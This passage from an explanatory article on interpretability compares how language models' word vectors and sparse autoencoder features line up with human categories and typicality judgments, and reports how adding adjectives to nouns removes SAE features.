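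The upward trend may also be levelling off. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, alignment in recent language models didn't follow the trend fitted to older models, though it partly did on the language benchmarks from the original work.

These findings are about the models themselves, since no SAE is involved, but they concern whole activation vectors. As with natural latents, they don't imply that either model has a single feature for cars.

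### Where models match human categories

People tend to prefer the word "dog" to "animal" or "spaniel". In 1976, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and colleagues called this middle level of category the basic level. Dogs have a lot in common and are easy to tell from cats, while animals in general share much less and spaniels are similar to other dogs. If models had the same preference, the basic level would be a sensible first guess for how broad a feature is.

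The available comparisons test how models group items rather than which level of abstraction they prefer. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments, which also recorded how typical of its category people considered each item. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. Because the analysis assigns items to a single set of categories, it can show whether a model groups robins with penguins, but not whether it prefers "bird" to "animal" or "robin".

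Shani and colleagues took word vectors from more than 40 language models and sorted them into as many clusters as there were human categories. They compared the clusters with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. The average score was about 0.45 for the vectors that enter the model and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60.

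Older word vectors such as Word2Vec matched human categories about as well as modern models did. Word2Vec learns from which words appear near each other, so simple patterns of word use must already contain much of this category structure. Matching human categories is therefore weak evidence that a modern model has a concept separate from the word.

Typicality was much harder to recover. The correlation between human typicality ratings and the similarity of an item's vector to its category's vector was below 0.2 for most models. The test used the vectors that enter the model, before context has affected them. In these vectors, "robin" isn't reliably closer to "bird" than "penguin" is, but a model could still represent robins as more typical at a later stage of processing.

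Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress concepts more aggressively than people do. They score a set of categories $C$ for items $X$ by adding the information that the categories preserve about individual items to the spread within each category:

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{i \in c}\|e_i - \bar{e}_c\|^2$$

Here $e_i$ is an item's vector, $\bar{e}_c$ is the average for its category, and $\beta$ sets the balance. Lower scores are better, and the models' clusters score lower than the human categories. But the clustering method, k-means, minimises the spread in the second term, so the human categories are at a disadvantage if they are scored with the same vectors. The boundary and typicality results don't depend on this comparison.

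### Repeating the comparison with SAE features

If SAE features are close to human concepts, the features active on "robin" and "penguin" should show how the two words are related more clearly than the raw vectors do. In August 2026, *Beyond a Bag of Features* tested this by putting each word into the sentence "This is a ..." and recording which features were active. It measured the similarity of two words by intersection over union (IoU), the number of features active on both divided by the number active on either.

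These sets broadly recovered the human categories, but generally no better than the raw vectors did, and often slightly worse. Their correlation with human typicality was about zero for most categories.

Both methods used the same models and sentences, so the SAE's failure to improve on the raw vectors reflects the method. Part of the problem may be that IoU ignores activation strength, so a feature that barely fires on "robin" counts as much as one that fires strongly. Weighting features by activation strength would show whether the SAE lost the information or the comparison discarded it.

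The researchers then added adjectives to nouns. If active features worked like a list of properties, "yellow shovel" should keep the features for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". They built 200 series with up to five adjectives and measured how many of the noun's original features disappeared:

$$R_k = \frac{|S_0 \setminus S_k|}{|S_0|}$$

Here $S_0$ is the set of features active on the noun alone, and $S_k$ is the set active on the same noun after $k$ adjectives. Typically, 20 to 60% of the features disappeared, and more disappeared as the researchers added adjectives.

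The model may still represent a yellow shovel as a shovel despite losing these features. Up to about 60% of the features lost in the middle layers had been active in earlier layers, usually on the noun itself. Most of those had a score near zero by the layer where they disappeared, so the model wasn't strongly suppressing them. Feature absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, showed a similar pattern.

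A feature for "a noun directly after 'a'" should fire on "a shovel" but not on "a yellow shovel", and losing it there would support a syntactic label. Such features can't account for all the losses, because features continued to be lost after the first adjective had separated "a" from the noun. Comparing "a yellow shovel" with "a green shovel" would keep the grammar and position the same, so any features lost there would have to depend on the colour or the word for it.
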